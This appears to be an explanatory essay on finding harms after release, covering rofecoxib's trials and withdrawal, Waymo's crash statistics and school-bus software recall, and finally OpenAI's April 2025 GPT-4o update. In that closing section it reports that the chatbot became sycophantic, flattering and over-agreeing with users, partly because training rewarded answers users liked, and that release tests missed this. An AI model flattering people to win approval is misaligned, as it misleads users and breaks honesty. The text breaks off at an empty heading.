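Aspirin, ibuprofen, naproxen and similar painkillers reduce inflammation by blocking the enzyme COX, but this also weakens the stomach's protection against acid. Bombardier, Laine and colleagues, in *Comparison of Upper Gastrointestinal Toxicity of Rofecoxib and Naproxen*, cite an estimate that each year the resulting damage put more than 100,000 Americans in hospital and killed 16,500. In 1987 researchers found evidence that COX has two forms. COX-1 is always active in the stomach lining and in platelets, while cells make COX-2 mainly where tissue is inflamed. A drug that blocked only COX-2 should therefore relieve pain without causing ulcers.

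Several companies developed such drugs. When rofecoxib went on sale, Merck had good evidence that it relieved pain but had not clearly shown that it was safer for the stomach. As Drazen (2005) points out in *COX-2 Inhibitors*, Merck therefore could not claim the advantage for which the drug had been developed.

### The VIGOR trial

Merck ran a trial called VIGOR (Vioxx Gastrointestinal Outcomes Research) to get the missing evidence. In the first half of 1999, investigators in 22 countries enrolled 8,076 people with rheumatoid arthritis and randomly assigned them to rofecoxib or naproxen. The daily dose of rofecoxib was 50 milligrams, twice the maximum approved for long-term use. Over a median of nine months, 56 patients on rofecoxib had a confirmed ulcer, bleed or similar problem in the upper gut, compared with 121 on naproxen. The most serious of these problems occurred in 16 patients on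 rofecoxib and 37 on naproxen.

The trial also found that 0.4% of the rofecoxib group had heart attacks, compared with 0.1% of the naproxen group. The published paper described this as a lower rate on naproxen. That wording fit one of two possible explanations, that naproxen had prevented heart attacks. Naproxen blocks COX-1 in platelets, as aspirin does. The investigators had foreseen that it might reduce clotting, so they had arranged for independent committees to review heart attacks and strokes.

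The other explanation was that rofecoxib caused heart attacks, and researchers already had a possible mechanism for that too. In January 1999 Garret FitzGerald's group at the University of Pennsylvania reported that healthy volunteers who took celecoxib, another COX-2 inhibitor, excreted less of a breakdown product of prostacyclin, which inhibits clotting. Pharmacologists had thought that blood vessels make prostacyclin with COX-1, but this result suggested that COX-2 produces much of it. COX-2 inhibitors do not stop platelets from making thromboxane, which promotes clotting, so their effect might be roughly the opposite of low-dose aspirin's.

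According to *Eicosanoids, prostacyclin and cyclooxygenase in the cardiovascular system*, such findings worried specialists before there were any clinical data, and the VIGOR results began a serious debate. But a change in the urine of healthy volunteers did not show that patients would have heart attacks, and a more fully tested theory about the heart had recently failed in CAST. The evidence was too limited to keep a drug off the market, but it was a good reason to run a trial. Drazen notes that nobody began a randomised trial with heart risk as its main question. *Socio-historical analysis of the social importance of pharmacovigilance* describes how scientists urged the FDA to ask for one, but the agency required only new precautions on the label, which appeared in April 2002, almost two years after the agency received the VIGOR results.

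VIGOR could not settle the dispute because both explanations predicted more heart attacks on rofecoxib than on naproxen. They predicted different results for a comparison with placebo. If naproxen was protective and rofecoxib harmless, patients on rofecoxib would have heart attacks at the same rate as patients on placebo.

The difference was so large that naproxen seemed unlikely to explain all of it. By the full count, there were 20 heart attacks on rofecoxib and four on naproxen, so naproxen would have had to prevent 80% of heart attacks to account for the whole difference. Aspirin roughly halved further heart attacks in ISIS-2, and it typically prevents about a third in long-term trials on people with heart disease. But with so few events, the 95% confidence interval for the relative risk was wide, from 1.7 to 20. At the lower end, naproxen would have needed to prevent only about 40%.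 In 2000, chance combined with a protective effect was still a possible explanation, but doctors could not safely assume it was the right one.

### Three missing heart attacks

The published paper, which appeared in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in November 2000, gave only percentages, based on 17 heart attacks in the rofecoxib group instead of 20. *Expression of Concern*, by the journal's editors Curfman, Morrissey and Drazen (2005), explains that they learned of the other three heart attacks in 2001 but believed these had happened too late to be included. Lawyers suing Merck then obtained a memorandum dated 5 July 2000, which showed that at least two of the paper's authors had known about the three heart attacks four and a half months before publication.

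Adding the three cases raises the relative risk from 4.25 to 5, but it matters more for the paper's account of who was in danger. The paper had reported that 38% of the heart attacks occurred in the 4% of patients who should have been taking aspirin because of a condition such as an earlier heart attack, and that the difference among the other patients was not statistically significant. This suggested that doctors could deal with the problem by giving aspirin to a small group. All three missing heart attacks were among the other patients, and including them changed the count in that group from nine against four to 12 against four. Even the larger difference could have been due to chance, but the results no longer supported the idea that only the high-risk patients were affected.

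According to CMAJ, Merck replied that the three heart attacks had occurred after a cut-off date set in advance. The company also said that it had told the FDA about them in 2000 and that they were presented publicly in February 2001, according to ABC News' *Doctors Upset Over Latest Vioxx Revelation*. This is a fair defence against the charge that Merck hid them from the regulator, but it does little to justify leaving them out of the journal on which many doctors relied. The editors later objected that the trial had stopped counting heart attacks a month earlier than stomach problems. They also found that someone had deleted other data on heart risks from the manuscript two days before it was first submitted.

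With every case included, patients on rofecoxib had 21 fewer severe gut complications and 16 more heart attacks than those on naproxen. Merck had a financial interest in how people read those numbers, and some of the authors worked for the company, but the drug itself could not try to influence the result. The missing cases distorted the report of the trial but did not change what rofecoxib did to the patients, and anyone with the full data could correct the error.

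### The APPROVe trial and the withdrawal

The comparison with placebo that eventually settled the matter came from APPROVe (Adenomatous Polyp Prevention on Vioxx), a trial designed to test whether rofecoxib could prevent new growths in the bowel. *Cardiovascular Events Associated with Rofecoxib in a Colorectal Adenoma Chemoprevention Trial* (Bresalier, Sandler and colleagues, 2005) reports that 2,586 people who had already had such growths removed took either a placebo or 25 milligrams of rofecoxib a day, the highest dose recommended for long-term use. The plan was to treat them for three years.

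A committee that did not know who was taking which drug reviewed every suspected heart attack, stroke or other serious clot. The rates in this table are per 100 patient-years, where one patient-year is one person followed for one year.

| Period | Events on rofecoxib | Events on placebo | Rate on rofecoxib | Rate on placebo | Relative risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 18 months | 22 | 20 | 1.33 | 1.13 | 1.18 |
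| After 18 months | 24 | 6 | 1.71 | 0.38 | 4.45 |
| Whole trial | 46 | 26 | 1.50 | 0.78 | 1.92 |

The 95% confidence interval for the overall relative risk was 1.2 to 3.1. Ten people died in each group, so the trial did not show that rofecoxib increased deaths. On the advice of the trial's safety board and steering committee, the investigators stopped treatment on 30 September 2004, about two months early. Merck withdrew the drug worldwide the same day.

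Bresalier and colleagues concluded that the extra risk became apparent only after 18 months, which would mean that people who had taken rofecoxib for a few weeks faced little extra risk. Chance probably exaggerated this pattern. The gap widened mainly because the rate of heart attacks and strokes on placebo fell by two-thirds, while the rate on rofecoxib rose by less than a third, and there is no obvious reason for people on placebo to have far fewer of them as they grow older. Blood pressure had already risen within four weeks of starting rofecoxib, and heart failure was more common from about the fifth month.

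A pooled analysis of randomised trials of rofecoxib, summarised in AAFP's *Tips from Other Journals*, found 52 heart attacks among patients on the drug and 12 in the comparison groups. The relative risk did not vary significantly with trial length. *Cardiovascular events associated with rofecoxib* (2008), the final analysis of the APPROVe trial, includes follow-up of the volunteers after they stopped treatment and describes the data as compatible with an early increase in risk. The harm therefore probably began within months, although it took years of follow-up to become clear.

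Two trials of related drugs found similar problems at about the same time. In one, celecoxib raised the risk of serious cardiovascular events 2.3-fold. In the other, patients given valdecoxib and a related injected drug for only ten days after heart bypass surgery had more such events within 30 days. Drazen concluded that the whole class of drugs was probably dangerous to the heart. Celecoxib stayed on the market with a warning, and a trial called PRECISION later compared it with naproxen and ibuprofen in about 24,000 people with arthritis and a raised risk of heart disease. In the trial's 2016 results, moderate doses of celecoxib were no worse for the heart than the older drugs. Differences in dose may partly explain the conflicting results. According to *Eicosanoids, prostacyclin and cyclooxygenase in the cardiovascular system*, scientists still did not fully understand how COX-2 protects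 the heart and blood vessels after almost 20 years of research.

### How many people rofecoxib harmed

David Graham, a safety scientist at the FDA, led a study of patients insured by Kaiser Permanente in California. *Risk of acute myocardial infarction and sudden cardiac death* (Graham, Hui and colleagues, 2005) compared patients who had suffered a heart attack or sudden cardiac death with similar patients who had not. Current use of rofecoxib was associated with about 60% higher odds of these events than current use of celecoxib. Doses above 25 milligrams carried roughly three times the risk. The study found no sign that naproxen was protective.

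They also estimated that rofecoxib had caused 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States. They based this range on the number of prescriptions, the rates of heart attack in other studies of people on painkillers, and the relative risks from the randomised trials. Americans had filled about 107 million prescriptions. If each lasted a month, patients took the drug for a total of nearly nine million patient-years, and the estimate works out to 10 to 16 extra cases per 1,000 patient-years.

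APPROVe found only about seven extra events per 1,000 patient-years, including strokes and other clots. At that rate, the American total would be about 64,000. The published range is therefore too high unless ordinary users were at considerably higher risk than the trial's volunteers. That is quite possible because APPROVe excluded people who had recently had a heart attack or stroke. A total in the tens of thousands seems very likely, but the exact number depends on assumptions that nobody can now check.

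*Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data* (Moslemzadeh, Souverein and colleagues, 2026) gives a much larger figure, suggesting that the drug may have caused 1.3 million extra events worldwide. This comes from multiplying the 16 extra events per 1,000 people in APPROVe by 80 million users. But people in APPROVe took rofecoxib every day for an average of 2.4 years, whereas many patients took it for a few weeks, so the figure is almost certainly far too high.

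### Why the earlier trials did not settle the question

Most trials of rofecoxib were too small or too short to show the harm clearly. In a six-month trial of 1,000 people, half of them on a placebo, about two people on placebo and four on rofecoxib would have a heart attack, stroke or other serious clot at the rates seen in APPROVe. A difference that small often arises by chance.

Merck's analysts pooled 23 rofecoxib trials, with more than 28,000 patients, and found no significant excess of cardiovascular events compared with placebo or with painkillers other than naproxen. This was the best evidence for the company's view, but the patients had contributed only about 14,000 patient-years, an average of six months each. The trials also covered several diseases and doses. Bresalier and colleagues suggest that the shorter treatment, or differences in which events investigators counted, may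 explain why the pooled result differed from theirs.

VIGOR's choice of patients hid part of the danger. The trial excluded anyone who had had a heart attack or bypass operation in the previous year or a stroke in the previous two, and anyone who needed aspirin. These are sensible precautions in a trial, but many older people with arthritis also have heart disease, and doctors could prescribe rofecoxib to them. The few high-risk patients who entered VIGOR had eight heart attacks on rofecoxib and none on naproxen.

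Because the trial compared rofecoxib with naproxen, Merck's explanation remained possible, and because the dose was high, doctors could hope that ordinary doses were safe. A placebo would have been hard to justify for people with painful arthritis, but APPROVe showed that one could be used in other patients.

A trial designed to answer the question would have been a practical size. To have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of risk, investigators need about 65 events. At APPROVe's rates, that takes about 5,700 patient-years, and 8,076 people had enrolled in VIGOR in roughly six months. Merck could probably have had an answer by 2002, or somewhat later if the danger took 18 months to appear.

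### What trials miss

Some harms are too rare for a trial to detect reliably. The antibiotic chloramphenicol, on sale from 1949, destroys the bone marrow of about one patient in 30,000. By the rule of three, even a trial of 90,000 people would have about a 5% chance of seeing no cases.

Other harms occur only in people nobody tested. Chloramphenicol also poisons newborn babies, whose livers cannot yet break it down quickly enough. In 1959 doctors in Los Angeles reported that about 60% of premature babies given the drug as a precaution had died, compared with about 19% of those given no antibiotic. A much larger trial in adults would not have revealed this. Reye's syndrome was both rare and largely confined to children.

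A harm may also appear long after the trial has ended. From about 1940, American doctors gave pregnant women diethylstilbestrol (DES), a synthetic form of the hormone oestrogen, to prevent miscarriage. A randomised trial with about 1,600 women showed in 1953 that it did not work, but many doctors kept prescribing it. In 1971 Arthur Herbst and his colleagues in Boston described eight young women with a vaginal cancer that was very rare at that age. Seven of their mothers had taken DES during the pregnancy. The researchers had matched each patient with four other women born at about the same time, and none of those 32 women's mothers had taken it.

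If DES were harmless, each of the seven exposed daughters would have had a one in five chance of being the patient in her group of five. The probability that all seven were patients would be (1/5)⁷, or about 1 in 78,000. Later studies put the risk of the cancer at about one in 1,000 exposed daughters. The 1953 trial could not have detected it, because the cancer usually appeared 15 to 25 years later, and in the daughter instead of the woman who took the drug.

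Rofecoxib made heart attacks, which were already common, somewhat more common. Drazen argues that such harms are harder to notice than rare ones, although they do more damage to public health. A doctor who sees sudden liver failure in a healthy young patient will ask what drug the patient has taken, but will not ask this about a heart attack in a 70-year-old with arthritis. Americans had more than a million heart attacks a year, so even 100,000 extra cases over five years would have increased the total by only about 2%.

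Safety problems commonly emerge after new drugs are approved. Brennan (2017), in *Significant Safety Events Found in a Third of FDA-Approved Drugs, Study Finds*, describes a study by Nicholas Downing and colleagues of the 222 new drugs that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010. Over a median follow-up of 11.7 years, 71 of them (32%) had at least one new safety event. The 123 events were three withdrawals, 61 boxed warnings (the FDA's most prominent label warnings), and 59 other safety announcements. Medical Xpress' *Safety events common for pharmaceuticals and biologics after FDA approval* (2017) reports that the first event came a median of 4.2 years after approval.

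Only three of the new drugs left the market for safety reasons, and a warning may concern a risk that patients can avoid, so these figures do not mean that a third of new drugs are bad. According to The Hospitalist, most of the main trials behind FDA approvals include fewer than 1,000 patients and follow them for six months or less, so regulators should expect to learn more later. The count also excludes any problems that went undetected.

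### How regulators look for harms after approval

Post-market surveillance, the search for harms after a product has been approved and is in general use, began with voluntary reports. Doctors, patients and companies that suspect a drug has caused harm report it to a national agency, and many agencies share their reports with VigiBase, a World Health Organization database. The reports don't count the people who took the drug without trouble, so analysts can't use them to calculate a risk. Instead, they look for complaints that make up an unusually large share of a drug's reports. If 4% of the reports about one drug mention liver failure, compared with 1% of the reports about all other drugs, the ratio is four. Analysts adjust these ratios for small numbers of reports, and specialists then examine the cases behind a high ratio.

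Spontaneous reporting depends on someone suspecting the drug. Moslemzadeh and colleagues cite an estimate that more than 90% of serious drug reactions go unreported. Patadia, Schuemie and colleagues (2018), in *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?*, searched VigiBase for reports linking rofecoxib to acute heart attacks. The reporting ratio did not cross the usual threshold until the last quarter of 2004, after Merck had withdrawn the drug. Of the 2,422 reports they eventually found, 93% concerned heart attacks that happened before the withdrawal, but publicity and lawsuits seem to have prompted people to report them afterwards. The search used a few narrow medical terms, so it may have missed some earlier reports.

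The alternative is to search medical records or insurance claims, which show who took a drug and who fell ill even if nobody connected the two. Patadia and colleagues searched European records covering 30 million people and found that rofecoxib was strongly associated with heart attacks by the third quarter of 2000. But people who need strong painkillers are often older and sicker than others, and the calculation did not correct for this, so the early signal might have been partly false.

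Moslemzadeh and colleagues dealt with this problem by comparing patients with themselves. They took British patients who had a heart attack, stroke or heart failure and checked whether each was using rofecoxib in the three months before the event and in earlier three-month periods. Patients were using the drug in 42% of the periods just before an event and 29% of the earlier ones. Lifelong differences between patients, such as genes, cannot explain this gap, since each comparison involves only one person. With this method, two years of records would have been enough to detect the harm.

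That result may be too optimistic. Sales of a new drug usually rise, so patients are more likely to be taking it in a later period than in an earlier one, even if it is harmless. A Danish study designed to correct for such trends still found the association after a year and a half, which makes the conclusion more believable. However, all these researchers knew which harm they were looking for. An agency that searches for thousands of possible harms at once will also find many false alarms, and records reach researchers months late.

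The FDA began its own database programme, Sentinel, in 2008, partly in response to rofecoxib. By 2016 it covered insurance data on 178 million people. Faster detection protects more patients if fewer take the drug before its harms are found, so Kravitz proposed a two-year ban on advertising new drugs to the public. Such a ban would have mattered for rofecoxib, which Merck promoted heavily on television.

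Regulators can also require more trials. The FDA approved voxelotor (Oxbryta), a treatment for sickle cell disease, in 2019 because it raised patients' haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood. Haemoglobin level was a surrogate endpoint, and the main trial had only 274 patients, so the agency asked for further evidence of benefit. In a later trial of 236 children at increased risk of stroke, eight died on voxelotor and two on placebo. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in nine. But deaths in a second trial were also higher than expected, and data from patient registries suggested that people had more attacks of severe pain on the drug than before taking it. Pfizer withdrew voxelotor worldwide in September 2024.

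## Driverless cars: judging a learned system by its crash record

Rofecoxib was the same drug in 2004 as when the FDA approved it in 1999, so evidence about it could build up. A driverless car is harder to judge because its maker keeps replacing the software. Even so, driving is the best current test of black-box assurance for learned software. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs driverless taxis in several American cities. Opaque neural networks trained on driving data help its cars recognise objects and predict what other road users will do.

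Crashes involving driverless cars are unusually easy to count. Federal rules require companies to report them, Waymo publishes how far its cars drive, and millions of people drive on the same streets. But nobody assigns trips at random to a Waymo or a human driver, so researchers have to build a fair comparison from records that police and companies collected for other purposes.

### How many miles would be enough

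In 2016 Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they were safe. Americans drove nearly 3 trillion miles in a year, and 32,719 people died in crashes in 2013, a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Kalra and Paddock treated each mile as a trial and applied the reasoning behind the rule of three. If the probability of a death in any one mile is 0.0000000109, the number of miles n that would pass without a death only 5% of the time is

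n = ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − 0.0000000109) ≈ 275 million.

Human drivers would have about three deaths over roughly 275 million miles. A hundred cars travelling day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

This is a minimum, because it assumes that nobody dies. Estimating a death rate to within 20% would require about 96 deaths. At the human rate, that would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same hundred cars. Injuries are far more common, at 77 reported per 100 million miles, so about 4 million miles without one would show a rate below the human one. At the time, Google's test fleet of 55 cars had driven 1.3 million miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test drives alone could not prove driverless cars safe before companies released them. They called for other methods of testing and for regulations that could change as evidence came in.

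The problem is much worse for aircraft. Designers of life-critical computers have traditionally aimed for a failure probability between one in ten million and one in a billion for a mission of one to ten hours. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to check the strictest of these targets by testing. A system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight fails on average once in 10 billion hours. The first failure would take an average of 1.14 million years to appear if one copy were tested, or 114 years if 10,000 copies were tested at once. Even a target ten times looser, one failure per billion flight hours, would take 3 billion failure-free hours to establish by the rule of three, or about 340,000 years for a single copy.

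Butler and Finelli also considered two ways around this. One is to have separate teams write the same program and let the versions check each other. If each of two versions fails once in 100,000 hours, and the failures are independent, both will fail in the same hour only once in 10 billion hours. But separate teams may find the same inputs difficult, and then their programs will fail together far more often. Engineers can't rule this out without the testing that the method was supposed to avoid.

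The other way is to correct each fault as it appears and extrapolate from the improvement. In one experiment that Butler and Finelli analysed, a program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first correction to 0.0008 after the sixth. If the trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the aviation target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

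A driverless car can be judged on its crash record only because human drivers set a standard low enough to test against. They kill someone about once every 90 million miles, and a large fleet can drive that far in months.

### Waymo's record

By the end of June 2026 Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. Most of this distance came from running a public taxi service, including the stretches between passengers, so most of the evidence arrived after release, as it did for rofecoxib. The company publishes percentages and differences, which imply approximately these counts:

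| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers over the same distance | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | −82% |
| An airbag opened in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | −95% |

Waymo counts crashes even when someone else was at fault. Nearly half of the reduction in injury crashes comes from intersections, where its cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles, compared with an expected 404 for human drivers. The reduction is much smaller for rear-end crashes, with 88 against an expected 169, presumably because a careful car can still be hit from behind.

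The figures for human drivers depend on a series of choices. Waymo's analysts start with police records and traffic estimates for the counties where it operates, and keep only passenger vehicles on streets other than freeways. They give more weight to the neighbourhoods where Waymo drives most, since dense areas have more crashes. They count each vehicle in a crash separately, because both vehicles in a collision between two human drivers add to the total miles driven. They also raise the human figure for injury crashes, because people don't report about 32% of these crashes to the police. Without this correction, Waymo's rate of injury crashes would still be about 74% lower than the human rate. They don't correct the figures for airbag or serious injury crashes, which if anything favours the human drivers.

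Some differences remain. The traffic data cannot be adjusted for time of day, and none of these cities has much snow. Waymo's cars often drive empty between passengers, so there are fewer people on board to be injured. Waymo replies that airbags open whether or not anyone is on board, and that the reduction in crashes that open airbags is just as large.

A more basic objection is that the average human driver is a low standard, since the average includes drunk drivers and old cars. The car's age seems to matter little. Waymo describes a study with the insurer Swiss Re, covering 25 million miles, in which its cars led to 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers in general and 90% fewer than people driving recent models. Nobody has a good estimate of how far sober, attentive people drive, so Waymo cannot calculate a crash rate for them. The comparison with all drivers shows what happens when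 Waymo's cars replace ordinary traffic, which is more useful to a city deciding whether to allow them than to a careful driver deciding whether to ride in one.

### The insurance institute's check

In July 2026 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, published its own comparison. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) compares about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024 with 222 billion miles by human drivers in the same places.

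The main difficulty was that companies had to report scrapes that no ordinary driver would mention to the police. Researchers removed duplicate reports and cases where the automation was off or no real crash had occurred. They then read the descriptions of the remaining 736 crashes, from several companies, and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one. An opened airbag made a crash reportable, but a complaint of pain from someone who then left the scene did not. They judged only 22% of the crashes reportable, including 64 in which a Waymo was driving itself with no one supervising.

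That gave Waymo a crash rate 68% below that of human drivers, and an injury crash rate 81% below theirs. Some of the researchers' decisions were debatable, but Waymo would have been no better than human drivers only if they had found about 200 reportable crashes instead of 64. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), the paper behind the announcement, also reports that Waymo's cars ran into the back of other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, and that other vehicles ran into them 40% less often.

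In the institute's study, Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin. Waymo began limited operation in Austin only in 2024, so the sample there was small, and one or two crashes could have changed the percentage a great deal. Waymo's later figures, from 21 million miles in Austin, show 84% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had. These figures measure a more serious kind of crash, so they do not directly contradict the institute's result, but chance is the most likely explanation for most of the difference between the two.

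This is good support for Waymo's own analysis, because the two groups filtered the reports differently and reached nearly the same figure for injuries. The support is not fully independent, since the crash reports and the mileage both come from Waymo. Other companies do not publish their driverless mileage, so the institute could not calculate their crash rates. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) notes that Waymo's cars did not use freeways during the study period, although 22% of the crashes that human drivers report to the police happen there. Teoh and his co-authors warn that nobody can keep reading crash descriptions one by one as fleets grow.

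### What the record shows about deaths

Waymo does not publish a separate count of fatal crashes. Its figures imply three crashes that killed or seriously injured someone, two in the San Francisco area and one in Phoenix, although the number could rise as police reports arrive. News reports describe two deaths in 2025. In San Francisco, a speeding car hit vehicles waiting at a red light, including an empty Waymo, and killed a person in another car. In Tempe, near Phoenix, a motorcyclist hit the back of a Waymo and was then struck by a second car. Neither Waymo seems to have caused the crash, but the human death rate also includes people who were hit while driving correctly.

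271 million miles is almost exactly the distance that Kalra and Paddock calculated. Human drivers would have had about three deaths over that distance at the national rate, so two deaths is very weak evidence of a difference. The 95% confidence interval for Waymo's rate runs from about 0.1 to 2.7 deaths per 100 million miles, so the true rate could be a tenth of the human one or more than twice as high. The national rate is also only a rough guide, because it includes country roads and freeways. Waymo says it has not driven far enough to test for a difference in deaths.

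There are indirect reasons to expect fewer deaths. Serious injuries are a surrogate endpoint here, and a better one than premature heartbeats were, because violent collisions cause most serious injuries and most road deaths. Waymo's cars also do not speed, and they have no driver who could be drunk or looking at a phone. Waymo simulated its software in reconstructions of fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona. The software avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who had started them, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results are evidence about how the cars avoid deaths, but Waymo ran the simulations itself and based them on crashes that people had caused.

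Software may also injure or kill people in ways that human drivers rarely do. In 2023 a driverless car from Cruise, then a rival of Waymo, hit a woman whom another car had knocked into its path. The Cruise car stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. A simulation of human accidents would not include a crash like this.

Direct evidence may come sooner than Kalra and Paddock's larger numbers suggest. If Waymo's true death rate is 80% below the national rate, about 580 million miles would give a more than 80% chance of showing that it is lower. Waymo (2026) reports that its cars drive more than 4 million miles a week, so they should pass that total by the end of 2027. This calculation assumes that the death rate is the same across all those miles.

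### The update that sent cars past school buses

When an American school bus stops to let children on or off, it flashes red lights and swings out a stop sign. Other drivers must stop and wait. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars began driving on too early after stopping for school buses. The company explained why in a filing to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, published as *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025).

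The software had long included a feature to keep the cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated 20 August 2025, which Waymo installed widely in mid-September, changed how the software predicted what other road users intended to do. After the change, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle. The feature then made the car move off to clear the road, even though the bus still had its lights flashing or its stop arm out. The danger came from the combination of the old feature, which had not caused this problem before, and the new prediction method, which the filing does not describe as faulty in itself.

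The first known case was on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 miles per hour for a bus and then continued. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October. Its *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) says media reports prompted the investigation. Waymo's engineers found the cause that month while examining a rise in such incidents. On 30 October the company decided to release a correction ahead of its normal schedule, and it installed the correction in stages between 5 and 17 November. On 10 December it filed a recall of 3,067 vehicles, all of which already had the new software. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations connected with the fault and no collisions.

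The Austin school district had meanwhile counted more incidents than that. Topka (2025), in *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, an email from the head of NHTSA's defects office, mentions 19 documented cases and the district's request that Waymo stop driving while children travel to and from school. In one case, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), a car stopped briefly and then continued while a student was crossing the street. CBT News' *Waymo issues software recall after 19 illegal school bus passings in Texas* reports that the district recorded another violation on 1 December, two weeks after Waymo had finished installing the fix.

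In a case from the following month, by contrast, the software was right to wait, and a human whom Waymo employs to help in doubtful situations made the mistake. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account from the federal accident investigators, describes an empty Waymo that was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus in Austin on 12 January. The car sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered no, and the car drove past the bus. Five other vehicles also passed the bus while it was stopped.

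On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a new query into whether the correction had worked, because most of the incidents it had identified happened after 17 November 2025. The query covers 2,895 vehicles. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) notes that a query is not a finding and that the total number of incidents is confidential. Waymo replied that it had significantly improved how its cars behave around school buses. It said it had received no school bus citations since March, which St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (2026) also reports.

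Both accounts can be true. The faulty release was in general use for about two months, while the later period lasted nearly a year, minus the summer holidays. Waymo was also driving more each month, so the rate of violations could have fallen sharply even if most of them came later. People were also looking for them by then. Still, a complete fix would have left few violations. Waymo's engineers had found a real cause and corrected it, but the January case suggests it was not the only one.

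### A good average and a systematic fault

None of these incidents appears in the table of Waymo's crashes, because no car hit anyone. The company's record with pedestrians was excellent throughout. Campus Safety's *Waymo Issues Recall After Self-Driving Cars Pass Stopped School Buses* quotes its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, as saying that Waymo had twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers. That was a fair description of the average, but stopped school buses make up a tiny part of city driving, so a car could handle them badly and still have a very low crash rate overall. If a car had hit and seriously injured a child, Waymo's total of serious crashes would have risen from three to four, compared with 58 for human drivers.

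Human drivers pass school buses illegally too, as five of them did in Austin that morning. But they mostly make their mistakes independently, while cars in a fleet share software and tend to make the same mistake in the same situation. A fleet's trips are therefore not the independent trials that the rule of three requires. An advantage of shared software is that Waymo could correct the whole fleet in under two weeks, which nobody can do with human drivers.

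Miller (2026), in *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*, reports a recall that June for a fault similar to the school bus one, after several Waymo cars drove past closed ramps into construction sites. People who see the same situation every day may be best placed to notice such patterns. Austin's school buses carry cameras that film passing cars, so the district could document violations that caused no crash.

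Many versions of the software also drove the 271 million miles. Waymo argues for pooling them because dividing the record would leave too few crashes in each part, and because safety researchers often group similar devices from different manufacturers. It also points out that recent miles count most, because the fleet has grown so fast. The cars drove about 50 million of the miles between April and June 2026. Pooling is reasonable if the aim is to measure what Waymo has done for road safety so far. But an update can make the cars worse in some situation, as the August release did, and then the miles driven before it are evidence about a different product. Unlike a drug company that changes its manufacturing, Waymo does not need a federal agency's approval for a new release.

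Waymo uses a separate process to decide whether each release is ready. It tests every candidate against set criteria and makes a safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe enough for its use. The August release presumably went through this process but was still deployed with the fault.

A large fleet can quickly show whether a new release causes many more injury crashes. At 4 million miles a week, Waymo's cars drive about 35 million miles in two months and would normally have around 23 injury crashes. If a release doubled that number, the company would soon know. Deaths are too rare for this check, because even human drivers would average only about 0.4 deaths over the same distance. To collect 275 million miles on a single release, Waymo would have to leave it unchanged for 16 months, without fixing any faults.

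## The GPT-4o update of April 2025: a fault that passed release tests

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished installing a new version of GPT-4o, the model that then ran its chatbot ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. The chatbot had become sycophantic, meaning that it flattered people and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI's tests missed this fault even though it appeared in ordinary conversations, whereas Waymo's release that August went wrong in a rare situation. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first account of what had happened.

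### How OpenAI updates and tests ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), a fuller account published on 2 May, explains that the company had made five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year. Engineers start with a base model and train it to imitate good answers written by people or by other models. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers to a prompt, a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The score combines several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. Engineers often test many small changes separately, then combine them into one candidate for release.

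In 2025 each candidate went through four kinds of test. Automatic evaluations used fixed sets of questions to score it in areas such as maths, coding and personality. Expert testers judged its behaviour in long conversations, which OpenAI informally calls "vibe checks". Safety evaluations could block a release, but they mostly checked whether a malicious user could get dangerous help. OpenAI also measured deception and invented facts, mainly to track progress. Finally, in an A/B test, OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their ratings and usage with those of people on the old one.

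An A/B test is close to a randomised trial, because a program normally picks the users at random. It is also highly representative, since the users ask whatever they would have asked anyway. But the one for this update measured whether people liked the answers, which is a surrogate endpoint if the aim is to benefit them.

### The update and its withdrawal

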